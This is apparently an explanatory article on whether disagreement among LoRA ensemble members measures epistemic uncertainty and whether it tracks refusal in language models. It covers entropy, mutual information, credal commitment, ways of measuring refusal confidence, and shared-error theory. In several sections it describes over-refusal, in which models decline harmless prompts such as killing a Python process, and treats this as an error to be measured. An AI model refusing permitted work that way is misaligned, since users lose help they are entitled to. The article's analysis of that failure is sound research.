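# Ensemble disagreement as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, and whether it tracks refusal in language models

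## Ensembles, kinds of uncertainty and kinds of refusal

Ensemble disagreement is the extent to which several versions of a model respond differently to the same input. An *ensemble* is a group of models, called *members*, whose outputs are combined or compared. Machine-learning researchers often treat disagreement between members as a sign that the training data probably did not determine the answer and that the output deserves less trust.

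Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, complicate this because they can also decline to answer. Suppose that five copies of one model, each trained a little differently in the final stage, receive the question "How do I kill a Python process?" Three explain how to stop a running program written in the Python language. Two refuse, with a sentence about not assisting with violence. The split might mean that the model has too little knowledge of computing, or that its training left the boundary between harmless and harmful requests unclear. It might also mean very little, if the two refusals result from chance differences in the order of the copies' training examples. If all five copies had refused, there would have been no disagreement, even though they should plainly have answered.

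### Making several models out of one

*Pretraining* a language model on a large, general body of text sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller, more specialised dataset, such as questions paired with good answers. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight, so each fine-tuned version takes up as much storage as the original.

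Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced low-rank adaptation, which takes less memory and storage than fine-tuning all of a model's weights. The developer freezes the original weights and trains only a small addition to them, a *LoRA adapter*. If *W* is one of the model's weight matrices, with *d* rows and *k* columns, the adapted model replaces it with *W* + *BA*. *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, and the rank *r* is a small number that the developer picks. In GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, a square matrix with 12,288 rows holds about 151 million numbers, while a rank-2 pair *B* and *A* for the same matrix holds about 49,000. *B* starts as all zeros, so training begins from the original model. With adapters of rank 4 on some of GPT-3's matrices, the file for each fine-tuned version shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred versions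 share one frozen copy, so they need about 354 gigabytes in total, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full models.

Using ensembles to measure the uncertainty of neural networks is older than that. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed training the same network several times, five by default, and averaging the predictions. Each run started from different random weights and used the data in a different order, which made the members different enough to be useful. The averaged predictions were less certain on inputs unlike the training data, as they should be. The paper also tested *bagging*, which gives each member its own random resample of the dataset, but this made results worse. A resample drawn with replacement contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, so each member trains on less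 information.

The size of language models made this recipe hard to apply to them. Two groups built ensembles of fully fine-tuned language models in 2022, but storage and memory limited them to models of about 1.5 billion weights. In *LoRA Ensembles for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023) avoided this limit by giving each ensemble member its own adapter on one shared model. Their base model, Meta's LLaMA-13b, takes up 25 gigabytes, while an adapter for it takes up about 30 megabytes. Ensembles of five were usually more accurate than a single adapter, and their stated probabilities usually matched the results better.

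Members of a deep ensemble start from different random weights, but fine-tuned members all start from the same pretrained ones, which gave reason to doubt that ensembling them would work. Adapters add a little randomness, because the matrix *A* starts out random. Wang and colleagues tested the sources of difference separately on a set of commonsense questions, varying only the starting values in one condition and only the order of the data in another. Either source alone produced a working ensemble, and data order contributed more.

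Later work makes the ensemble members differ on purpose. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) trained five adapters that differ in random seed, the parts of the network they modify, rank, learning rate (how large a step each update takes) and the resample of the data. Resampling had hurt deep ensembles, but the aim here is different. The five adapters are meant to represent fine-tuning choices that the data gives no reason to prefer over one another, and to show which answers depend on those choices. Manchingal and colleagues concede that five adapters are only a sparse sample of the plausible choices.

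The members of a LoRA ensemble share their pretraining, where a language model acquires most of its knowledge. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) trained small models that shared varying amounts of training before being trained separately. The more training the models shared, the less they disagreed, and the decline followed a simple mathematical curve. They conclude that LoRA ensembles are markedly less diverse than ensembles of separately trained models. A three-to-two split among five adapters therefore depends partly on how the ensemble was built, and a different recipe could have produced a unanimous vote on the same prompt.

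### Two kinds of uncertainty

Researchers look at disagreement because they hope it isolates *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from what a model has not learned. More data or a better model could reduce it. *Aleatoric uncertainty* remains even for an ideal model, because several outputs are possible. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin toss and a Swahili word. Nobody can do better than even odds on a fair coin toss. A person who speaks no Swahili may also be at even odds on whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but a dictionary would end that uncertainty.

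Balabanov and Linander (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, give counterparts for language models. After the words "The color of the sky is", several colours are reasonable continuations, and more training would not reduce them to one. After "Large language models are", a model trained before the term existed may well produce a fluent continuation that nobody should trust. Fluency makes this problem hard to detect, and a single model's probabilities can be concentrated on one answer either because the evidence supports it or because fine-tuning happened to favour it.

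Looking at each member's prediction individually can help tell these cases apart. Manchingal and colleagues point out that five adapters that each prefer a different answer can have the same average prediction as five that all hedge in the same way. The usual disagreement score, *mutual information*, therefore takes the spread of the averaged prediction and subtracts the average spread of the individual predictions.

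Researchers disagree about where aleatoric uncertainty ends and epistemic uncertainty begins. For the prompt "The square root of 123456789 equals", Balabanov and Linander class a model's uncertainty about the next digits as aleatoric, even though the answer is definite, because the model's architecture may be unable to do the calculation however long it trains. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues count uncertainty as epistemic if a more capable model could resolve it, which would include this case. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) review the dispute in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* and point out that what counts as reducible depends on what one is allowed to change.

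Some researchers would drop the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic". In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that each word has been used for several distinct quantities. They also argue that the usual disagreement score only estimates the uncertainty that more data would remove, and sometimes does so very poorly. Others, including Sale and colleagues (2026), defend the distinction and attribute the failures to particular mathematical versions of it. The terms remain useful for saying what one hopes to measure, but a disagreement score directly measures how much the ensemble members disagree, and experiments are needed to check whether it tracks missing knowledge.

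### Safety refusal and abstention

The source of a system's uncertainty may matter mainly because the system can decline to answer. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that a decision-maker can often refuse or postpone a decision. Language models decline for two different reasons, which *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes. In a *safety refusal*, a model declines a request because it is harmful or disallowed, even though the model may be able to fulfil it. In an *abstention*, the model lacks a sufficient basis for a reliable answer because the evidence is missing, the question rests on a false premise, or the model never learned the fact.

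Papers use the terms for refusal differently, which causes some confusion. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2025), uses "abstention" for any refusal to answer and distinguishes three grounds for it: the question itself, the model's knowledge, and human values. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) sorts refusals into "cannot" and "should not". The "should not" category includes requests that would be illegal to carry out, while "cannot" covers missing skills, invalid premises, and tasks that need an ability the model lacks, such as processing images.

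A model may refuse because it doesn't know the answer or because it shouldn't give it, and "I can't help with that" fits either case. Lim and colleagues found that the two kinds of refusal are distinct inside the model but not fully independent. The difference matters a lot for ensemble disagreement. If five members give five different dates for a battle, at least four must be wrong, which is a direct reason for the system to abstain. If the members are asked how to make a nerve agent, they might agree on every step of the chemistry, but their agreement would not make answering acceptable.

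### Right and wrong refusals

A refusal can be a mistake, and so can an answer. *RISA* (2026), which describes a method for correcting a model's refusals while it runs, gives each prompt a target label, "refuse" or "answer", and compares it with what the model did. There are four possible results:

| | The model refuses | The model answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The prompt should be refused** (a request for working malware) | Correct refusal | Under-refusal |
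| **The prompt should be answered** ("How do I kill a Python process?") | Over-refusal | Correct decision to answer |

*Over-refusal* is refusing a prompt that should be answered, and *under-refusal* is answering a prompt that should be refused. The Python question comes from *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which attributes over-refusal to a superficial resemblance to harmful prompts. The question contains "kill" and "how to kill a python", though its intent is harmless. Training a model to reject more harmful prompts tends to make it reject more of these lookalikes too. *RISA* therefore reports both the rate of correct refusals on harmful prompts and the rate of over-refusals on harmless ones. A model that refused everything would get the best possible score on the first measure and the worst on the second.

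The same table works for abstention, except that the correct label can differ between models, because a better-informed model should answer a factual question that another should abstain from. Whether a prompt is too harmful to answer depends on a policy, so that label is the same for every model under the policy. In both cases the label has to come from outside the ensemble.

Each prompt belongs to one row of the table, and each ensemble member's decision falls in one of the two columns. In a three-to-two split, either two or three members are therefore wrong, but the split does not show which ones. If the vote is unanimous, the members are either all right or all wrong, and the vote does not show which.

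### Three questions about disagreement

Whether disagreement "works" for refusal can mean any of the following:

1. Does disagreement predict wrong answers? This concerns the content of what the members produce when they answer, and it bears on when a system should abstain.
2. Does disagreement fall when a model is confident in refusing? *Refusal confidence* is how strongly a model favours refusing a given prompt. Researchers measure it from the model's probabilities, from repeated sampling, or by asking the model.
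3. Does disagreement show whether refusing is right? This concerns the rows of the table, and nobody can answer it without the target labels.

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. An ensemble might flag its own factual errors very well and still refuse the Python question unanimously. A yes to the question about refusal confidence would also be partly due to arithmetic. If five members refuse with an average probability of 0.99, none can be below 0.95, so they can hardly disagree, whether the refusal is correct or mistaken.

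One standard measure in experiments on these questions is *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a score such as disagreement ranks a random wrong case above a random right one. With an AUROC of 0.8, the wrong case has the higher disagreement in four out of five such pairs. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a lower value means that the score tends to rank right cases above wrong ones.

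*Coverage* is the share of prompts that a system answers. To find the accuracy at 80% coverage, a researcher discards the 20% of prompts with the highest uncertainty scores and calculates the share of the remaining answers that are correct.

*Calibration* is agreement between the probabilities assigned to predictions and how often those predictions are true. In an example from Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, when a calibrated model assigns 70% to a word, that word comes next in 70% of such cases. Calibration does not require much knowledge. A model that ignored the context and always predicted each word at its overall frequency in the language would be perfectly calibrated but nearly useless. Neither calibration nor good ranking guarantees the other. Halving every confidence score that a system produces would spoil good calibration but leave the AUROC unchanged.

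## How disagreement and refusal confidence are computed

A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and these probabilities sum to one. Disagreement scores compare the probabilities that ensemble members give to the same options. Balabanov and Linander used only multiple-choice questions because the comparison is much simpler when the whole answer is a single token, such as "B". Refusals are harder to compare because a model can word them in many ways, so the first example assumes that each member's probability of refusing is already known.

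Suppose that an ensemble has five members, and that each member either refuses a prompt or answers it. Their probabilities of refusing three prompts are:

| Prompt | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Member 5 | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

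Every member almost always refuses prompt A. Every member refuses prompt B half the time. On prompt C, two members almost always refuse, two almost always answer, and one refuses half the time.

### Entropy, mutual information and variance

Most of the scores build on *entropy*, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. If p(a) is the probability of option a, the entropy is

H(p) = −Σₐ p(a) log₂ p(a)

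where the sum runs over all the options. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. Entropy is 0 when one option is certain, 1 bit when two options are equally likely, and 2 bits when four are. A member that refuses with probability 0.98 has an entropy of 0.14 bits. Some papers use natural logarithms and report *nats* instead, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

For an ensemble, the calculation has four steps:

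1. Average the members' probabilities for each option.
2. Take the entropy of that average. This is the *predictive entropy*.
3. Take the entropy of each member separately and average the results. This is the *mean member entropy*.
4. Subtract the mean member entropy from the predictive entropy. The difference is the *mutual information*.

Writing M for the number of members, pₘ for the probabilities of member m, and p̄ for the average, this gives

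mutual information = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ)

*Variance* is simpler. It takes a single option, such as refusing, and averages the squared distance between each member's probability and the mean:

variance = (1/M) Σₘ (pₘ(a) − p̄(a))²

For the three prompts, the scores are:

| Prompt | Predictive entropy (bits) | Mean member entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
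| A | 0.141 | 0.140 | 0.0015 | 0.00004 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.17 |

Predictive entropy is high whenever the ensemble's average prediction is uncertain, whatever the cause. Mean member entropy is high only when the individual members' predictions are uncertain, while mutual information and variance are high only when those predictions differ from one another.

Averaging the members' refusal probabilities discards information about how much they differ. Prompts B and C both have a mean of 0.5, so a system that sampled its decisions from the mean would refuse half the time on both. But on B all the members' probabilities are close to 0.5, while on C four of the five are far from it, some above and some below.

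There is another way to write mutual information, which Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use, as the members' average *divergence* from the mean:

mutual information = (1/M) Σₘ Σₐ pₘ(a) log₂ (pₘ(a) / p̄(a))

This form shows how much each member contributes. On prompt C, members 1 and 5 diverge from the mean by 0.86 bits each and members 2 and 4 by 0.71, while member 3 matches the mean and contributes nothing. Mutual information also measures how well a decision identifies the member that made it, when that member is chosen at random. On B, a decision gives no information about the member, and on C, a refusal points strongly to member 1 or 2. If three members were certain to refuse and two were certain to answer, the mutual information would be 0.97 bits, the maximum for five members on a two-way decision.

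Papers often give these quantities names that overstate what they measure. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Maheshwari and Raina, 2026) follows common usage in calling the mean member entropy "data uncertainty" and the mutual information "knowledge uncertainty". Ravanbakhsh and colleagues object that mean member entropy also includes any ignorance that all the members share. For example, Prompt B would get the same scores whether the policy on it is ambiguous or is clear but no member has learned it.

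Variance and mutual information usually rise and fall together, but mutual information gives more weight to differences near 0 or 1. Two ensemble members that assign probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 have the same variance as two that assign 0.97 and 0.99. The mutual information of the second pair is about thirteen times as large, because going from 0.97 to 0.99 cuts the probability of the other outcome from 3% to 1%.

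With more than two options, computing variance also requires choosing which option's probability to compare across the ensemble. The variance baseline in Manchingal and colleagues uses the probability each adapter gives to its own most likely token, even when that token differs between adapters. Two adapters that are each 98% sure of opposite answers therefore have a variance of zero, so a "variance" score in a paper may not measure disagreement about the answer.

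The number of members also matters, because a small sample tends to understate the spread of its population. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues therefore multiply their scores by M/(M − 1), which doubles the score of a pair and raises that of a five-member ensemble by a quarter. The correction assumes that the members are independent, and they note that theirs generally are not. Their preferred score, the *geometric spread*, is closely related to mutual information but averages the members' log probabilities instead of their probabilities.

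These formulas can also be applied to members that are not fine-tuned copies. Maheshwari and Raina used them with a single small model that answers multiple-choice questions about music. They showed it each question four times with the options in a different order and treated the four results as members. Before averaging, they had to realign the probabilities by answer, since otherwise the same answer under a different label would have counted as disagreement. Even after this correction, reordering the options shifted a lot of probability between answers without changing the ensemble's final choice, and in their experiment mutual information ranked errors worse than mean member entropy did. Disagreement of this kind comes from the model's sensitivity to option order and is a poor measure of what it knows about music.

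### The lowest and highest probabilities

Manchingal and colleagues record the lowest and highest probability that any member gives each candidate answer, instead of averaging the members' probabilities. They call these the answer's *lower probability* and *upper probability*. They describe this as a *credal* reading of the ensemble, after the term *credal set*, which means a set of probability distributions that one regards as plausible. Here the set contains every weighted average of the members' distributions. Each of these averages gives an answer a probability between its lower and upper probabilities, so one doesn't have to decide which members to trust more.

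The ensemble *commits* to an answer only if that answer's lower probability (the lowest any member gives it) exceeds the upper probability (the highest any member gives) of every other answer. Otherwise, it excludes any answer whose upper probability is below another answer's lower probability and returns the rest.

For the three prompts the rule gives:

| Prompt | Refusing: lowest to highest | Answering: lowest to highest | Result |
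| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.01 to 0.03 | Commits to refusing |
| B | 0.50 to 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.50 | Does not commit |
| C | 0.02 to 0.98 | 0.02 to 0.98 | Does not commit |

B and C get the same decision, but their intervals distinguish them. B's interval has no width, while C's covers nearly the whole range.

The rule has no threshold to set, which Manchingal and colleagues count as an advantage over scores such as mutual information, which need one. With only two options, the ensemble commits exactly when every member is on the same side of 0.5. If all five members refused prompt B with probability 0.51, the ensemble would commit to refusing. Commitment therefore shows that all members give the higher probability to the same option, and the lower probability, which Manchingal and colleagues report as the confidence, shows how strongly they favor it. They also give a version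 of the rule for cases where a wrong answer has a stated penalty.

One dissenting member can prevent a commitment. If a sixth member refuses prompt A with probability 0.4, the lower probability of refusing falls to 0.4 and the upper probability of answering rises to 0.6. The ensemble no longer commits, although its average probability of refusing is still 0.88. For a fixed list of options, extra members can only widen the intervals, so a ten-member ensemble will look more cautious than a five-member one built the same way. Commitment rates are therefore comparable only between ensembles of the same size.

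Suppose that prompt A is the harmless question "How do I kill a Python process?". The ensemble should answer it, but all five members refuse. The mutual information is still 0.0015 bits, the variance is still close to zero, and the ensemble still commits to refusing with a confidence of 0.97, because none of the formulas uses the correct label. Manchingal and colleagues likewise conclude that commitment under their own rule measures the model's agreement with itself and does not determine whether the model should answer a request.

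### Measuring refusal confidence

In the example, each member's probability of refusing was given. In practice, researchers have to estimate it, and their methods differ in the resources they require and in what counts as a refusal.

The cheapest estimate looks only at the first token of the reply. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025), which is about detecting stock responses early, describes the usual version: add up the probabilities of openings that are typical of refusals. This takes a single pass through the model and no reply has to be written, but somebody has to list the openings by hand. *Steering to Say No* (2026) uses a variant for models that take images as well as text. It computes the log-odds of the refusal tokens against all other tokens:

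refusal score = log (P / (1 − P))

Here P is the total probability of the refusal tokens. With natural logarithms, the score is 0 when P is 0.5 and about 3.9 when P is 0.98.

The first token of a reply carries a lot of information about whether the reply is a refusal. *SDialog* (2025), a paper on a toolkit for building and testing chat agents, reports that Llama-3 8B Instruct gave "I" an average probability of 0.95 as the first token of its replies to harmful requests. For harmless requests, the most likely first token was "Here", with an average probability of 0.26. But "I" can also begin a helpful reply, such as "I'd suggest restarting the program", so a score that counts every "I" as a refusal will be too high for a model that often begins helpful replies that way.

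The first token may also not match what the model writes next. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the multiple-choice option with the highest first-token probability to the option the model chose in its written reply. For Llama2-7b-Chat, the two differed on 51.4% of questions, though the model is old and the test covered answers, not refusals. In Maheshwari and Raina's experiment, where the prompt ended with "The correct answer is:", first-token predictions agreed with the written ones. The reliability of the first token seems to depend on the model and on how tightly the prompt constrains the reply, so it needs checking each time.

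A longer opening is less ambiguous. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) uses the log-probability that a reply begins with "I can't" and compares it with labels for the full replies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to 11,000 prompts. The phrase accounted for about 88% of the refusals, and the score separated refused from answered prompts only moderately well (AUROC 0.764). A simple model fitted to the scores separated refusals from answers best at a log-probability of around −28, which is a probability of less than one in a trillion. Such scores can rank prompts by how likely the model is to refuse them, but they make no sense as the probability of refusing in the entropy formula.

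*Discern Truth from Falsehood* covers more wordings by adding up the probabilities of a fixed list of refusal phrases, including "I cannot", "I apologize" and "It is not ethical". The probability of each phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

P(refuse) = Σ P(phrase), where P(phrase) = P(token 1) × P(token 2) × …

Multiplying the token probabilities makes long phrases count for less. A phrase of six tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of only 0.53. The sum can be too low because it leaves out refusals that are not on the list. It can also be too high if the list contains both a phrase and a longer one that starts with it.

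Even so, the sum can show changes that a model's visible replies do not. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* tracked this probability for the prompt "Describe what happens when a hurricane forms" while fine-tuning a small model to refuse harmful requests. It reached about 10% in the early and middle stages of training, although the general quality of the model's responses held up and the most likely reply alone would not have revealed the change.

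In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) changed the training instead of using lists. They added a "refuse" token to the start of every refusal in the fine-tuning data and a "respond" token to the start of every other reply. After training, Llama-3 8B began each reply with one of the two tokens, and the probability of the "refuse" token served as its refusal confidence. A developer can have the model refuse whenever this probability exceeds a chosen threshold, and can change the threshold later without retraining.

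Jain and colleagues also trained a version with five refusal tokens, one for each category in their data, including safety, incomplete requests, and questions with no determinate answer. None of the list-based methods separates safety refusals from abstentions in this way.

The method works only for models trained with the tokens. Even these models can produce the "refuse" token and then answer anyway, so Jain and colleagues measured refusal rates by having another language model judge the full replies.

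The most direct approach is to let the model reply many times and count the refusals. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, collected 20 replies to each prompt, using five random seeds at each of four *temperatures*, a setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is. A second language model labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. The share of refusals is then an estimate of refusal confidence. Larsen's own summary score, the Safety Stability Index, is slightly different:

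stability = (number of replies with the most common label) / 20

The model refused one request for a copyrighted passage 10 times, answered it partially 7 times and answered it fully 3 times, which gives a stability of 0.5. A prompt scores 1 if the model refuses it all 20 times or complies all 20 times, so the index measures consistency but not whether the model tends to refuse or comply.

Counting replies has the advantage of measuring what the model actually writes, but the estimate is coarse. A model that refuses with probability 0.98 will refuse 20 times out of 20 in about two-thirds of such tests, which is the same result as a model that always refuses. The share of refusals also depends on temperature. At temperature zero the model always picks the most likely token, so if the token that starts a refusal has probability 0.6, the model starts a refusal every time. A share pooled over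 four temperatures therefore does not estimate any single probability in the model.

The judge also introduces errors. Larsen had two judges label the same replies from two of the models, and the judges agreed on 89.1% of the replies. For one model, the labels of 81 prompts changed between seeds at temperature zero, and at least 9 of them changed only because the judge was inconsistent.

Repeated sampling from one model also cannot replace an ensemble. Member 3 has a refusal probability of 0.5 on both prompts B and C, so about half of twenty replies to either prompt would be refusals. Pooling replies from all five members would also give about half refusals on both prompts. Measuring the disagreement on C requires sampling every member and counting each one's refusals separately.

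### Refusals worded differently

If the options are tokens instead of decisions, members that all refuse can appear to disagree. Suppose three members begin with "I" with probability 0.98 and "Sorry" with probability 0.02, and the other two have these probabilities reversed. Both openings lead to a refusal. The mutual information at the first token is 0.83 bits, which is higher than for prompt C, where the members actually disagree about whether to refuse. Adding the probabilities of the two openings into a single "refuse" option before computing the mutual information reduces it to zero.

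Manchingal and colleagues work through a real example of this, though with an answer instead of a refusal. They asked five adapters what people make for Diwali, based on a passage that mentions special holiday meals. The adapters gave the first token "special" probabilities of 0.684, 0.029, 0.245, 0.925 and 0.938. Most of the remaining probability went to "Special" with a capital letter. The lower probability of "special" was therefore 0.029, and the ensemble did not narrow the choice to one token. Four candidates remained, including "food", which no adapter had given a probability above 0.044.

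Their solution is to compare meanings. The procedure generates several complete answers and records the probability each adapter assigns to each one. It merges two answers only if every adapter classifies them as having the same meaning. In the Diwali case, all five candidate answers merged into one meaning, to which the adapters assigned total probabilities between 0.776 and 0.872. The remaining probability belonged to answers the procedure had not generated. To be cautious, the method adds this unexplored probability to the upper bound of every meaning, and it does not commit to an answer if the unexplored probability is larger than the lower bound of the leading meaning. Here the unexplored probability was at most 0.224, well below the lower bound of 0.776, and the ensemble committed to the right answer.

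The same procedure could merge "I can't help with that" and "Sorry, I won't assist", but how much to merge depends on what the score is meant to measure. The phrase list in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* contains both "It is illegal" and "I do not have access to". Combining them gives a reasonable estimate of whether the model will decline. But if one ensemble member declines because a request is illegal and another because it lacks the information, they count as agreeing even though their reasons differ.

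## Theory: errors that all members share

No disagreement score uses the correct answer, so low disagreement rules out only the errors on which the members differ. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate how much error remains, at least for ordinary text prediction, by separating the part of the members' error that disagreement reveals from the part it cannot.

### Splitting the loss

Their measure of error is the *loss* that pretraining minimizes. For a single token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It is 0 for a probability of 1 and 0.69 nats for a probability of one half. A model's overall loss is the average over a large amount of text.

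Even a model that knew the true probability of every continuation would have some loss, because text is not perfectly predictable. This minimum is the *irreducible loss*, or the floor, and it corresponds to aleatoric uncertainty. A better model could avoid any loss above the floor. For a calibrated model, this reducible loss equals the information about the next token that is in the context but not in the model's prediction, so Ravanbakhsh and colleagues identify it with epistemic uncertainty. They tested 45 public models for miscalibration by fitting corrections that used only a model's predictions. These corrections lowered the loss by less than 0.34%, although other corrections might have revealed more miscalibration.

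Now pool the members' predictions into one. Write L̄ for the members' average loss, L_pool for the loss of the pooled prediction, and E for the floor. Subtracting L_pool and adding it back gives

L̄ − E = (L̄ − L_pool) + (L_pool − E)

The first bracket is the loss that pooling removes, which Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call the *visible* part. The second is the loss that remains after pooling, which they call the *invisible* part.

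Suppose the members' average loss is 2.30 nats per token, the pool's loss is 2.25 and the floor is 2.00. The members' average loss is then 0.30 nats above the floor. Pooling removes 0.05 of this excess, so disagreement captures one sixth of the epistemic uncertainty. Measuring disagreement alone gives the 0.05 but doesn't show whether the remaining excess is 0.25 or zero.

### Geometric spread

The visible part can serve as a disagreement score only if one can calculate it without knowing the next token, and this depends on how one pools. Geometric pooling averages the members' log probabilities for each token y, turns the averages back into probabilities, and divides by their total Z so that they sum to one:

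p_G(y) = (1/Z) exp( (1/M) Σₘ log pₘ(y) )

Taking logarithms shows that the pool's log probability exceeds the members' average log probability by −log Z for every token y. The pool's loss is therefore lower than the members' average loss by the same amount. This amount, averaged over contexts, is the *geometric spread*. It is zero when all members agree and positive otherwise.

For example, suppose two members give a word probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, and there is only one alternative. The geometric means are 0.6 for the word and 0.245 for the alternative, so Z is 0.845 and the spread is 0.168 nats. If the word comes next, the members' average loss is 0.511 and the pool's loss is 0.342. If the alternative comes next, the losses are 1.407 and 1.238. The gain is 0.168 nats in both cases, apart from rounding. Ordinary averaging would gain 0.080 nats in the first case and 0.357 in the second,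 so its gain on a given prompt depends on the outcome.

Mutual information pools the members' predictions with the ordinary average, and it measures how much pooling raises the entropy rather than how much it lowers the loss. It nearly equals geometric spread when the members' predictions are close together, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found similar trends with both. They do not consider mutual information a complete measure of epistemic uncertainty, because it leaves out the ignorance that all members share. Geometric spread leaves it out too, but its exact relation to the loss lets one estimate how much it misses.

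### Sources of shared error

One source of shared error is limited capacity. If a model is too small to represent the best prediction, so is every other model of the same design, so retraining it from new random weights will not reveal the problem. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues emphasise this source, but it cannot be the only one, because separately trained models of different designs also share mistakes.

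Ensemble members can also share an error because of a gap in the training data. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case in which a hidden coin toss matters only in a region that the training examples never cover. In that region, the answer matches the coin 90% of the time. A model that has seen no examples from the region can do no better than 50:50, which is an uncertainty of 0.693 nats. Knowing the coin would reduce this to 0.325 nats, so the epistemic part is 0.368 nats. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on this problem. Their mutual information fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 nats at the end, while the true value stayed at 0.368.

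The networks stopped disagreeing because they were trained well enough to all predict 50:50, the single best prediction given the data. They would also pass any test of calibration. Prompt B in the earlier example is the same case, where every member refuses with probability 0.5.

Young also analyses a linear model with more weights than training examples, so many different solutions fit the data perfectly. The members do disagree in this case, but the variance of their predictions grows with the square of the scale of the random starting weights. Doubling that scale quadruples the variance, even though the ensemble has learned just as much from the data. Both cases are idealised, and Young places practical ensembles somewhere between them.

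Members can also share the systematic errors of their training method. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, divide a model's expected error into noise, bias and variance. Bias is the distance between the truth and the average prediction over all possible datasets and training runs. An ensemble can estimate only the variance. If its members differ only in random seed, it also misses the part of the variance that comes from which training set of a given size was used.

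Jiménez and colleagues tested an ensemble of ten networks on a curve-fitting problem. Where the curve was hard to learn, all the networks smoothed it over in the same way. The ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty was therefore low there, and the error was counted as noise in the data, which had almost none. They recommend treating such estimates as lower bounds. That is a sensible default, but Young's linear model shows that disagreement can also overstate what there is to learn if the starting weights are large.

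### How much is visible in practice

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the split on public families of language models whose developers had released several training runs at each size. The members differ only in their random seeds. The test text is web pages from August 2026, which the models are less likely to have trained on. The table gives the visible share for the smallest and largest models in each family. C4 and Dolma are the text collections used to train the two DataDecide families.

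| Family | Members at each size | Number of weights | Visible share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia | 6 to 10 | 14 million to 405 million | 8.1% to 11.7% |
| DataDecide, C4 | 3 | 7 million to 1.28 billion | 5.3% to 11.8% |
| DataDecide, Dolma | 3 | 191 million to 1.28 billion | 9.5% to 11.6% |
| Delphi | 3 | 447 million to 9.7 billion | 9.3% to 14.4% |

So roughly 85% to 95% of the members' reducible loss does not show up in their disagreement, even though they share no training. The shares in the table assume the highest floor that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues consider plausible, and a lower floor would make those shares smaller.

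They also paired Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models of similar size, and trained their own small models that predict text one character at a time. In every family, the spread shrinks as a power of the number of weights N:

spread ∝ N^(−γ), with γ between about 0.08 and 0.20

A model ten times as large therefore has 17% to 37% less spread. The invisible part shrinks faster, by about 32% to 53% for the same increase in size, so the visible share can grow while disagreement falls. From the smallest Delphi model to the largest, the spread fell by 48% and the total reducible loss by 66%. The larger Delphi models also trained on more text, so size alone does not account for the change.

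Hard tokens seem to be part of the reason spread declines slowly. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues sorted tokens by how uncertain a fixed reference model was about them. As the models grew, the members soon came to agree on the easy tokens, while disagreement on the hard ones persisted and made up a growing share of the total.

Nobody can measure the floor directly, yet it determines whether the visible share grows and how fast. In the earlier example, moving the floor from 2.00 to 2.20 would raise the visible share from one sixth to one half without changing any prediction. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate the floor by extrapolating from the losses of models of different sizes, and cap it at the lowest loss reached by any model they tested. This gives 0.26 to 0.33 nats per byte of text. For every floor in this range, the visible share grows with model size. With a floor of zero, the share shrinks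 with size in all the public model families, but text would have to be perfectly predictable, so this reversal is not a serious possibility. The exact shares are still uncertain. For models with a trillion weights, the study's extrapolated central estimates of the visible share run from 13% to 33%. The law for the spread does not depend on the floor.

A score that captures a tenth of the error on average may still show well where the error is large. To test this, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used a stronger model's predictions as a stand-in for the truth. For the largest models in the four public families they tested, spread accounted for 27% to 54% of the variation in the members' error from one context to another, compared with 10% to 27% for a single model's entropy. For the character-level models, entropy did better at every size. The test misses mistakes that the stronger model also makes,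 so it probably makes both scores look better than they are.

### Members that share their training

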